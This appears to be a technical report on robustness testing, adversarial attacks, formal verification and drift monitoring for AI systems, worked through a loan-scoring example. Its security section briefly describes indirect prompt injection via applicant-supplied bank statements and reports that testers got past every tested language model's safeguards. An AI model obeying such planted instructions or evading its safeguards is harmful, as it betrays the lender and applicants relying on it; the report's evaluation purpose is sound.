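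The Spanish supervision agency's guide (AESIA, 2025) covers more kinds of model than the ISO/IEC draft. It applies stability to decision trees and rule-based systems as well as neural networks, so a company with a tree-based loan model can use it. The ISO/IEC draft calls an output stable if it does not change, while AESIA also allows it to change "in a controlled manner". A supplier who tells the bank that its model is stable should say which definition it used.

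AESIA's method has six steps: set the objectives and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust. If it is not, the provider goes back to an earlier step and repeats the process until it reaches its goal. The guide allows the provider to improve the model, but also to rethink the experiments or change how it collects the data. Repeated testing is risky because a model that is not robust may eventually pass by chance. The model with a true drop of seven points has a 7% chance of passing one test of 2,000 cases, but about a 30% chance of passing at least one of five. The provider should record every failed attempt and use fresh data for the final test. Otherwise an examiner who sees only the last report will think the system is more robust than it is.

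One of the guide's examples is a system that helps the police identify false reports of crimes. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. To test whether small changes in wording affect the classification, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports. It makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of Spanish words. It then compares the system's outputs for the original and new versions.

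The example is clear enough for another tester to copy, but it gives no pass mark. Using equal numbers of true and false reports also makes the overall result hard to interpret. If the provider tests 100 of each, and the system changes its answer for eight true reports and two false ones, the overall failure rate is 5%. But the rate needed for the risk analysis is the one for people who reported a real crime, which is 8%.

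Random word changes also imitate people's writing poorly. The test changes ten words in a 200-word report. If one of them is "not", the new version may describe a different event, and the system might be right to change its answer. Most of the other versions will contain odd sentences that no victim would write. Spelling mistakes, regional vocabulary and events told in a different order would be more realistic, though someone would have to check that each version still describes the same crime.

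AESIA's other example, a system that recommends employees for promotion, shows that people can provide some of a system's robustness. The company combines data from several sources, and some employees' records may be incomplete, so the system lists everyone with less information than average and alerts staff to fill the gaps. The lender could similarly send every application with an empty bureau field to a loan officer. The tester would then measure how reliably the system detects empty fields, as well as how badly it scores applications without the bureau data. She would also need to check whether the lender has enough loan officers to handle an outage that affects every application.

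The guide's annex lists many metrics, such as root mean squared error and area under the curve. Most measure ordinary performance, and they measure robustness only when a provider calculates them both before and after a disturbance.

### One standard or many

Each of these examples depends on knowledge of a particular use, which is why Tamponi and colleagues would limit general standards to shared principles, vocabulary and minimum evidence, and add several layers beneath them:

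- standards for particular domains, which identify the risks at each stage of a system's life
- a catalogue of disturbances for each domain, with their causes and possible remedies
- a repository of tests, metrics and thresholds, which the European standards bodies would maintain and to which providers could propose additions
- guidance on which benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes suit each use (a sandbox is a test environment that an authority supervises)

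The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Even Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards may be more efficient to develop and maintain. With general standards, a company that sells similar scoring software to banks, landlords and employers would not have to follow three methods that might contradict one another. Detailed standards can also go out of date before the committee finishes voting on them.

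The ISO/IEC draft imposes real constraints even though it is a general standard. A company in any sector has not followed its method if it sets its limit after seeing the result or never tests two disturbances together. But a general standard cannot specify whether the company should expect income errors of 2% or 10%. Under the draft, companies should base their thresholds partly on the "existing body of knowledge" and good practice for the use in question. In credit scoring, someone has to collect that knowledge first. A shared catalogue of common form errors and their frequencies would help even without a pass mark, because an examiner could see when a company's tests were unrealistically mild.

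The proposed repository would need careful supervision, since providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass. Tamponi and colleagues would treat such proposals as informative until an official update, which limits the harm a self-serving test could do. They also note that many researchers use other definitions of robustness because copyright keeps the standards from the public. Even the unfinished ISO/IEC draft costs 67 Swiss francs. A public repository would let outsiders notice when a test was too easy.

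### Rewording questions for language models

The statement reader in the loan example uses a general-purpose language model, and for such models even the choice of words can be a disturbance. The usual measure of their ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each appear in a single wording. A score that depends heavily on that wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to real users.

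Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini, one of the 34 models, write five paraphrases of each question, and kept the answers in the same order. On average, the models changed their answers across wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Scores usually fell as well. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better.

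The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. A bank can therefore trust these benchmarks more for choosing the better of two models than for checking whether a model meets a required threshold, such as 80% correct answers. Stability also has limits as a measure, because some of the weakest models in the study were very consistent and mostly wrong.

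Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, and had a language model reword them. A second model discarded any rewording that seemed to change the answer, leaving an average of 20 rewordings per problem. They then tested eight open models, all far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of the school mathematics problems right in their original wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one.

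Phi-4 may answer most rewordings correctly despite its figure of 38.2%. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, and the chances are independent, it will get 20 out of 20 right only 36% of the time. The figure falls as testers try more rewordings. It is still useful when a single failure does serious harm, but two suppliers can compare their figures only if they used the same rewordings.

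Adding white space to a problem made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while turning it into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Some of these errors may come from the study's method. The models answered each wording only once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the white space from the small computing differences that sometimes change an answer to identical text. No person checked whether the rewordings kept their meaning, either. In one example, printed with part of the text left out, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information to work out the total thickness of four books. The printed part contains none of the books' measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the omitted part had none either.

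When Thakur and colleagues used different models to write the rewordings, check them and judge the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The effect is large in every version of the test, though its exact size is uncertain. They also found that rewording made nearly one in five of the models' most confident answers wrong. This counts against the ISO/IEC draft's suggestion that low entropy, which means high confidence, indicates robustness.

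Other researchers blame the scoring for much of the apparent sensitivity. A program that looks for the letter B will mark the answer "the second option" wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such rigid scoring with a language model acting as judge and found much less variation with the judge. On newer benchmarks, the ranking of models also stayed fairly similar across 12 prompt templates, with a correlation of 0.81. Rigid scoring probably explains part of the earlier results, but it can't explain all of them, since Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as judge. The loan example helps reconcile the findings, because it shows that an average can stay fairly steady while many individual answers change, as some of the changes cancel out.

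More capable models can be very robust to some prompt changes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no special instructions, an instruction to act as an expert, and a strict answer format. No model's score differed significantly between the conditions. The study then applied a stricter test, which required scores to be equivalent within a margin of two percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons. The small models passed none, because their results varied too much to show either a difference or equivalence.

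An equivalence test is a good model for a robustness decision. A company that reports "no significant difference" may only have run a test too small to detect one. In an equivalence test, the company must show that any difference is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand, so uncertainty counts against a pass. The rule that the upper end of the loan model's interval must stay below six points works the same way.

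A strong model that handles one change of format well may still do poorly with another. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36.4% and 66.9% on five legal classification tasks when the prompt included worked examples in a standard format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time. The paper attributes the poor result on that task to the prompt format, not to a lack of ability.

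Models with similar baseline scores can also differ in robustness. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.3% and 88.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their results diverged sharply when they had to follow a prescribed format. If the software company replaced its statement reader's model with a cheaper one with the same benchmark score, it would have to repeat the robustness tests.

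Those tests should use variations that occur in the bank's real statements. The company could present the same statement with its columns in a different order, with other abbreviations for a carer's allowance, or as a poor scan, and check whether the reader still finds €1,930 of income. One variation per statement would probably be too few. Thakur and colleagues found that a single rewording revealed only 30% of the problems on which a model's answer could change, while ten revealed 93%. The company should also run each unchanged statement several times to tell how many errors come from the changes and how many would have happened anyway.

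## Measuring robustness in the worst case

A loan broker who earns a commission on every approved loan has a reason to look for changes that would turn a refused application into an approved one. Typing errors occur regardless of their effect on the score, but the broker can try many small changes and submit only the one that works. A model's average performance under random errors is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the broker's applications. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, and adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand such inputs.

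### A model with two inputs

Suppose a simple loan model uses an applicant's existing debts (a) and recent missed payments (b), each rescaled so that 1 is a typical value. It calculates the score 3a + 4b − 5 and refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant at the point (1, 1) scores 2, so the model refuses her.

The worst-case question is whether the decision stays the same for every input within a distance r of hers. If f is the model's decision, x is her data and x′ is an altered version, the requirement is:

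f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The answer depends on how the tester measures the distance ‖x′ − x‖. In straight-line distance, the quickest way to lower the score is to reduce both inputs in proportion to their weights, 3 and 4. Moving one unit in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the nearest change of decision lies 2/5 = 0.4 away, at (0.76, 0.68). If each input may instead move by up to the same amount r, the worst change reduces both by r and lowers the score by 7r, so the limit is 2/7, or about 0.29. A supplier's promise of stability "within 0.35" would therefore hold only under the first measure.

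Suppose each input may move by up to 0.3. If the broker lowers both by 0.3, the score falls to −0.1 and the applicant gets her loan. Only about one in 860 permitted changes alters the decision, so a tester who tries 100 of them, chosen uniformly at random, has an 89% chance of missing this weakness.

The gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a model computes its score by adding or subtracting each one, an attacker who can change every number by ε can shift the score by 3,072ε. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only about 55ε, because they mostly cancel out.

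*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial and probabilistic robustness in 229 trained models. It measures adversarial robustness with attacks that search for the worst permitted change, and probabilistic robustness as the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random change. Training against attacks usually improved both. Training aimed at random disturbances kept accuracy on unaltered data higher but produced less adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more practical for many applications, where the risk of error only has to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for typing errors, but not for a broker's deliberate changes, because nobody can assign those a stable probability.

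### How a proof works

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the part of the robustness series on formal methods, sets out a way to assess robustness in the worst case. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a requirement. The user describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement and the range of inputs it covers, and runs a tool. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

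Neural networks are harder to analyse than the model above because they contain units that switch on and off. The most common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A tiny network with two such units might be:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), score = 0.6 − h₁ − h₂

At (1, 1), both units output zero and the score is 0.6. Suppose each input may move by up to 0.2, and the decision changes if the score falls below zero.

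The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Each input lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so a − b lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and each unit outputs a value between 0 and 0.4. This gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2 for the score, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is too low because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. A solver splits the problem into two cases, a ≥ b and a ≤ b. In each case one unit outputs zero, so the score is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The score is therefore always positive, which proves that the decision is stable.

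Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network a few times, so they are practical for large networks. However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything. An exact solver can in principle settle every question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each unit that might switch between active and inactive. A network with 300 such units could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. The best current tools combine the two methods. They calculate bounds, split a case only where its bounds are too loose, and drop each case once its bounds are tight enough.

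Most of these proofs are local, covering only inputs close to one test case, so a proof for one applicant is no guarantee for the next. A global property holds for every possible input, but ISO/IEC warn that such properties are hard to specify when individual inputs have no meaning by themselves, as with the pixels of a photograph. They are easier to specify for inputs such as an aircraft's speed and distance, or an applicant's income and debts.

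### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual competition tests these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

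| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

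The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the questions about the 138-million-parameter classifier allow only one pixel to change, which makes a proof much easier. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have layers that combine information from every part of the input, and ISO/IEC call these layers the hardest part to verify. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, although the team that proposed them had removed the easy questions. A general-purpose language model, such as the one in the loan system's statement reader, usually has billions of parameters, so the software company can't expect a proof for it.

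Even small networks can take a long time to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that he had trained to resist small changes. He allowed 1,000 seconds for each question. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, after almost 35 days of computing in total.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark contains few questions with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks. Its result could be a real advance or a software fault, and readers can't tell which from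 the competition's scores. An examiner who receives such a proof should ask for a version that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want to require competitors to provide checkable proofs in the long term.

Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the bank's computer rounds its numbers, so a case extremely close to the boundary may come out differently in use than in the proof.

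### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no change within the following straight-line distance can alter the majority:

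r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the two-input loan model, with σ = 0.5, the model would refuse about 78.8% of the noisy copies of the applicant's data. Since Φ⁻¹(0.788) is 0.8, the distance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the exact calculation.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the operator must estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If 788 of 1,000 copies end in refusal, the operator can be 99.9% confident of a distance of about 0.33. With 100,000 copies and the same proportion, the distance rises to 0.39. The guarantee is probabilistic because there is a small chance that the sample is misleading.

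The method uses only the model's answers, so it works for a model of any size or design, given enough computing power to run the model many times. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified correct answers for 49% of the test images at a distance of 0.5. That distance is small for an image with 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, each can change by only about a third of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

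The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to the ordinary model. If the software company certified its loan model this way, the bank would have to run the model many times on each application, with noise added.

### What a failed attack shows

Most robustness figures come from attacks, which are quicker than proofs. An attack program searches for a permitted change to the input that makes the model fail. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the altered input, but if it finds none, a different attack might still succeed.

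The designers of one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks hid counterexamples where standard attacks would have trouble finding them. Across 60 questions, a simple tool that combines a standard attack with basic bounds found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A company that had used only the standard attack could have reported that its network passed every test.

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, reduces this problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives RobustBench's figures as of July 2026. The limit 8/255 lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

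| Images and limit | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten categories), 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack. Even after years of work on a simple task, the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when an attacker makes changes that people would barely notice. ISO/IEC (2021) had already described such errors as built into deep neural networks and not simple to fix.

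The 75.3% figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it, whereas a proof gives a lower bound. For one of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% of the test images keep their correct label under any change up to 8/255, and it ran out of time on another 1.3%. If the tool made no mistakes, the true figure is between 35.5% and 36.8%. The 75.3% figure comes from a different model, which may well be more robust. But a buyer who sees "75%" and "35%" on two data sheets should know that the first is the share of images an attack failed to break and the second is the share proved robust.

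The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the standard on statistical methods, has only two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness, which it measures as the error rate when changes to the input are limited to a fixed size. The methods it suggests include a single-step attack from the mid-2010s that is easy to defend against. A supplier could use that attack, report a low error rate and still comply with the draft, so an examiner should always ask which attack was used.

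### Security standards

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is the draft European standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the paragraph on cybersecurity. It went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, with publication planned for January 2027. It covers five kinds of threat, which in the loan example might be:

- **Data poisoning:** someone slips false repayment records into the training data.
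- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a ready-made component that the company builds on.
- **Evasion:** the broker adjusts an application to get past the model.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone uses the model's answers to recover past applicants' data or copy the model.
- **Model flaws:** someone exploits a weakness in the model's design.

For each threat, the draft has measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, to resolve their effects and to limit the damage. It also defines indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the system will later read. The statement reader is exposed to this because the applicant supplies the document.

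The draft's part on testing includes a clause on assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can determine the test result. A model may withstand a broker who sees only approvals and refusals, but be easy to defeat for a dishonest engineer at the software company who has a copy of the whole model.

CEN-CENELEC state that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because few networks can be verified, but it means two providers could meet the standard with very different evidence.

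Two other documents cover similar topics but lack the same link to the Act. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. An examiner can use this common vocabulary to check whether a company's test plan omits a whole class of attack. EN 304 223, published by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI through 13 principles that run from design to the end of a system's life. It calls for security testing before release but sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

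For general-purpose language models, security also includes resistance to misuse, which means refusing harmful requests even from people who try to get around the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that the time needed had risen from minutes to hours between two models released about six months apart. The time skilled testers need is therefore a more informative measure than pass or fail. A developer's statement that "no tester succeeded" means little unless it also gives the number of testers, their skill and how long they tried.

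### Whether a certificate helps a regulator

Regulators have good reason to doubt the value of a certificate that covers only tiny changes. In one of the competition's benchmarks, which tests how robots recognise objects indoors, the best tools proved 93 of 100 classifications stable. But the benchmark covers camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, and a camera on a moving robot shakes far more than that. Similarly, a certificate that covers errors of 1% in an applicant's stated debts does not apply when a broker leaves out a third of them.

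A certificate's coverage is even harder to describe for language. One benchmark turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of it. The verification tool α,β-CROWN checked whether a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in each box, and found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. But a point in the box may not match any sentence a person could write, so some of these failures may be harmless. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

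The case for certificates is stronger when a model has a modest number of inputs with clear meanings. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, proposed the benchmark on the remaining life of parts because aviation authorities demand high assurance before they approve safety-critical functions. Its robustness questions allow sensor readings to change by 5% to 40%, which is enough to matter in practice. Seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's questions, and 17 of the answers were counterexamples that engineers could study before an aircraft flew with the network. A regulator can repeat such a check and get the same answer, without judging how hard the company tried to break its product.

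A loan model is more like the aircraft example than the photographs, because its inputs are amounts in euros and numbers of months. A regulator could reasonably ask for proofs for such models, provided the company states the permitted changes in those units and reports the share of applicants for whom the proof succeeds. The proof will always fail for some applicants, because a few will fall just above or below any cut-off.

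Stability may also be the wrong property to prove for a loan model. ISO/IEC recommend it where the expected answer is similar across the whole range of inputs, but a lender wants the answer to change when an applicant's debts grow. It would be more useful to prove that higher debts, with everything else equal, never lower the estimated risk. The Collins benchmark includes questions of this kind around particular points, and for a small enough network a tool might prove the property for all applicants. The broker could still understate an applicant's debts, and the model would use the false figure, so the bank would need to check the figures with the credit bureau.

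## Detecting drift

Robustness tests and proofs describe a model before release, on the data the company had at the time. Once the bank starts using the loan model, the applicants, the economy and the software around the model keep changing, and the earlier results may no longer hold. This is usually called "drift", but the word covers several kinds of change, and a detector for one kind can miss the others.

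### Four kinds of change

Let x stand for the facts in an application and y for the outcome, default or repayment. The probability of each combination of the two splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

P(x) is how common each kind of applicant is, and P(y | x) is how likely an applicant of that kind is to default. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classifies drift by which of these changes.

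A change in the inputs alters only P(x). If the bank opens a branch near a university, more students apply, but each is as likely to default as similar students were before. The model's estimates for individuals stay as good as they were, but its average accuracy can change, as in the earlier example of a bank with many self-employed applicants.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given inputs x. For example, if interest rates rise, borrowers may default more often than last year's borrowers with the same incomes and debts. The applications look the same, but the relationship the model learned between applications and defaults no longer holds.

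When an outcome becomes more or less frequent, both the distribution of inputs and the probability of the outcome given those inputs usually change. Suppose 60% of people who default have a recent missed payment, compared with 20% of people who repay. If the default rate doubles from 8% to 16% and those shares stay the same, the proportion of applicants with a missed payment rises only from 23.2% to 26.4%. But the chance that such an applicant defaults rises from 21% to 36%, so a model trained on the old loans will badly underestimate it.

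The fourth change is in the model. If the developer replaces the language model behind the statement reader, the same bank statement may produce a different income even though P(x, y) has not changed.

The names for these changes are inconsistent. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) lists both "real concept drift" and "prior probability shift" as names for a change in P(y | x). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in the frequency of outcomes and contrasts it with "real concept drift". Lu and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y).

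Standards bodies have not settled how to define drift. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, distinguishes data drift, in which the statistical characteristics of the data change, from concept drift, in which the boundary between the right answers moves. It counts a class becoming more frequent as data drift. Neither term covers a vendor's update. NIST's risk framework lists data, model and concept drift as reasons why AI systems may need more maintenance, but does not define them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST (2026), still describes the field's common terminology as nascent.

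The Spanish guide from AESIA calls a change in P(x) data drift and a change in P(y | x) drift of the model, even though the model itself may be unchanged in the second case. A supplier that reports "no model drift" could therefore mean either that borrowers behave as before or that nobody has changed the software, so the bank should ask which is meant.

### The stability index and its warning line

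Lenders usually monitor P(x) with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band at the baseline, qⱼ, with the share now, pⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose a loan model sorts applicants into three bands by their estimated chance of default: low risk (below 5%), middle risk (5% to 20%) and high risk (above 20%). The bank refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

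| Band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(0.833) = 0.018 |
| High risk | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.117 |

The index is about 0.12, just above the customary warning line of 0.1. It measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a move from 35/50/15 back to 20/60/20 would give the same figure. Here more applicants look safe. They may actually be safer, or brokers may have learned which answers lower the score.

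The index also can't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the bank measures them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry on file, so a model that counts enquiries scores them as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

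The warning line comes from Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, found no earlier reference to the index. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 suggests further investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. Lewis did not derive these thresholds from a statistical test. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that lenders apply them without reference to the rates of false and missed alarms.

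Statistical theory gives a threshold that depends on the number of applications and the number of bands, whereas Lewis's is fixed. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applications, n, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With three bands, this product exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the 5% threshold for the index is 5.99/n. That is 0.0006 for the bank's 10,000 monthly applications, so an index of 0.117 cannot plausibly be due to chance. For a lender with 60 applications, the threshold is 0.1. With ten bands, it is 0.1 at about 170 applications.

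Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several cases. With 50 borrowers in ten bands and no real change, the index passed 0.25 in 23.6% of samples, so a small lender would often rebuild a sound model. With 500 borrowers and a real change equal to 0.1 on the index, it passed 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. They count this as a failure to detect the change, which seems unfair to Lewis because his rule calls only for investigation at 0.1.

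In their replacement, the lender decides in advance how far any band may move, say five percentage points, and then tests whether the true shift exceeds that limit, using a critical value that depends on the number of applicants and bands. The low-risk band in the example has moved by 15 points. The lender still has to choose the limit, but a manager can explain that choice to an examiner more easily than a value of 0.1 on a logarithmic index. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an even simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the example, the overlap is 20 + 50 + 15 = 85%.

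The index becomes infinite when a band is empty. Suppose the low-risk band falls from 20% to zero and the middle band grows to 80%. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula avoids an infinite result by leaving out empty bands, but it gives an index of 0.06, which is below the warning line even though a fifth of all applicants have moved. An examiner should ask how the bank's software handles empty bands.

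### When the index is zero and the model is worse

If the bands stay at 20/60/20 but defaults in the middle band double from 10% to 20%, every pⱼ equals its qⱼ, so the index is 0.

The bank approves the low-risk and middle bands, which contain 8,000 of its 10,000 applicants. Assuming 2% of low-risk borrowers default, the bank used to expect 40 defaults from that band and 600 from the middle one. The low-risk band still has 40, but the middle band now has 1,200, which raises the default rate among approved loans from 8% to 15.5%. Changing the bands or the warning line would not help the index detect this, because the index uses only P(x) and the change is in P(y | x).

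Conversely, an index above the line does not necessarily mean that the model is worse. In the first example, if borrowers in each band default at their old rate, the default rate among approved loans falls from 8% to 6.7%, because more of the borrowers are low-risk. An alarm on the inputs is a reason to look for a problem, but only weak evidence that there is one.

### Two other tests on inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. It compares the cumulative distributions, F, which give the share of applicants at or below each value:

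D = max |F_now(x) − F_baseline(x)|

For the three bands, the cumulative shares move from 20/80/100% to 35/85/100%, so D is 0.15. The test has a proper statistical threshold, but with enough data it flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a baseline of half men and half women with a later sample of 100,000 customers, 50.5% of them men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the change is too small to matter to any lender. The test also requires values with a natural order, so it works for incomes but not for ways of applying for a loan, such as in a branch, online or by phone.

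Both measures usually compare one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. Suppose half of last year's applicants had high incomes and high debts, and the other half had low incomes and low debts. This year, half have high incomes and low debts, and half have low incomes and high debts. Incomes and debts are each still split evenly, so the index and D are zero for both, even though half the applicants are now in a much weaker position than anyone was last year.

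A kernel two-sample test can detect this. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two cases are, and the test compares similarity within each sample with similarity between them. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the underlying quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, as:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

X and X′ are random cases from the first sample, and Y and Y′ are random cases from the second. If low is 0 and high is 1, last year's applicants are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and this year's are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The common Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two cases and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within each year and 0.607 between years, so:

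MMD² = 0.684 − 2 × 0.607 + 0.684 ≈ 0.155

The value is zero if the two distributions are the same. The analyst estimates each average from pairs of actual cases. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate, which leaves out the comparison of each case with itself.

The result depends heavily on the width. With σ = 10, almost all applicants look alike, and the same change gives an MMD² of only about 0.00002, which sampling noise could easily hide. A common remedy is to set σ to the median distance between all pairs of cases. The full calculation also takes a lot of computation, since comparing two months of 10,000 applications involves about 200 million pairs. A positive result doesn't show which input changed.

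Compressing the data first can help detect drift in complex inputs such as scanned statements. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting artificial changes in several datasets. They got the best results by passing the data through an already trained classifier and running two-sample tests on its outputs.

### Monitoring the error rate

Concept drift shows up in the model's mistakes, so the direct approach is to track them. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, published the best-known method in 2004. Their Drift Detection Method, or DDM, updates the error rate pᵢ after each new outcome i and calculates its standard deviation:

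sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. It then trains a new model on the cases since the warning.

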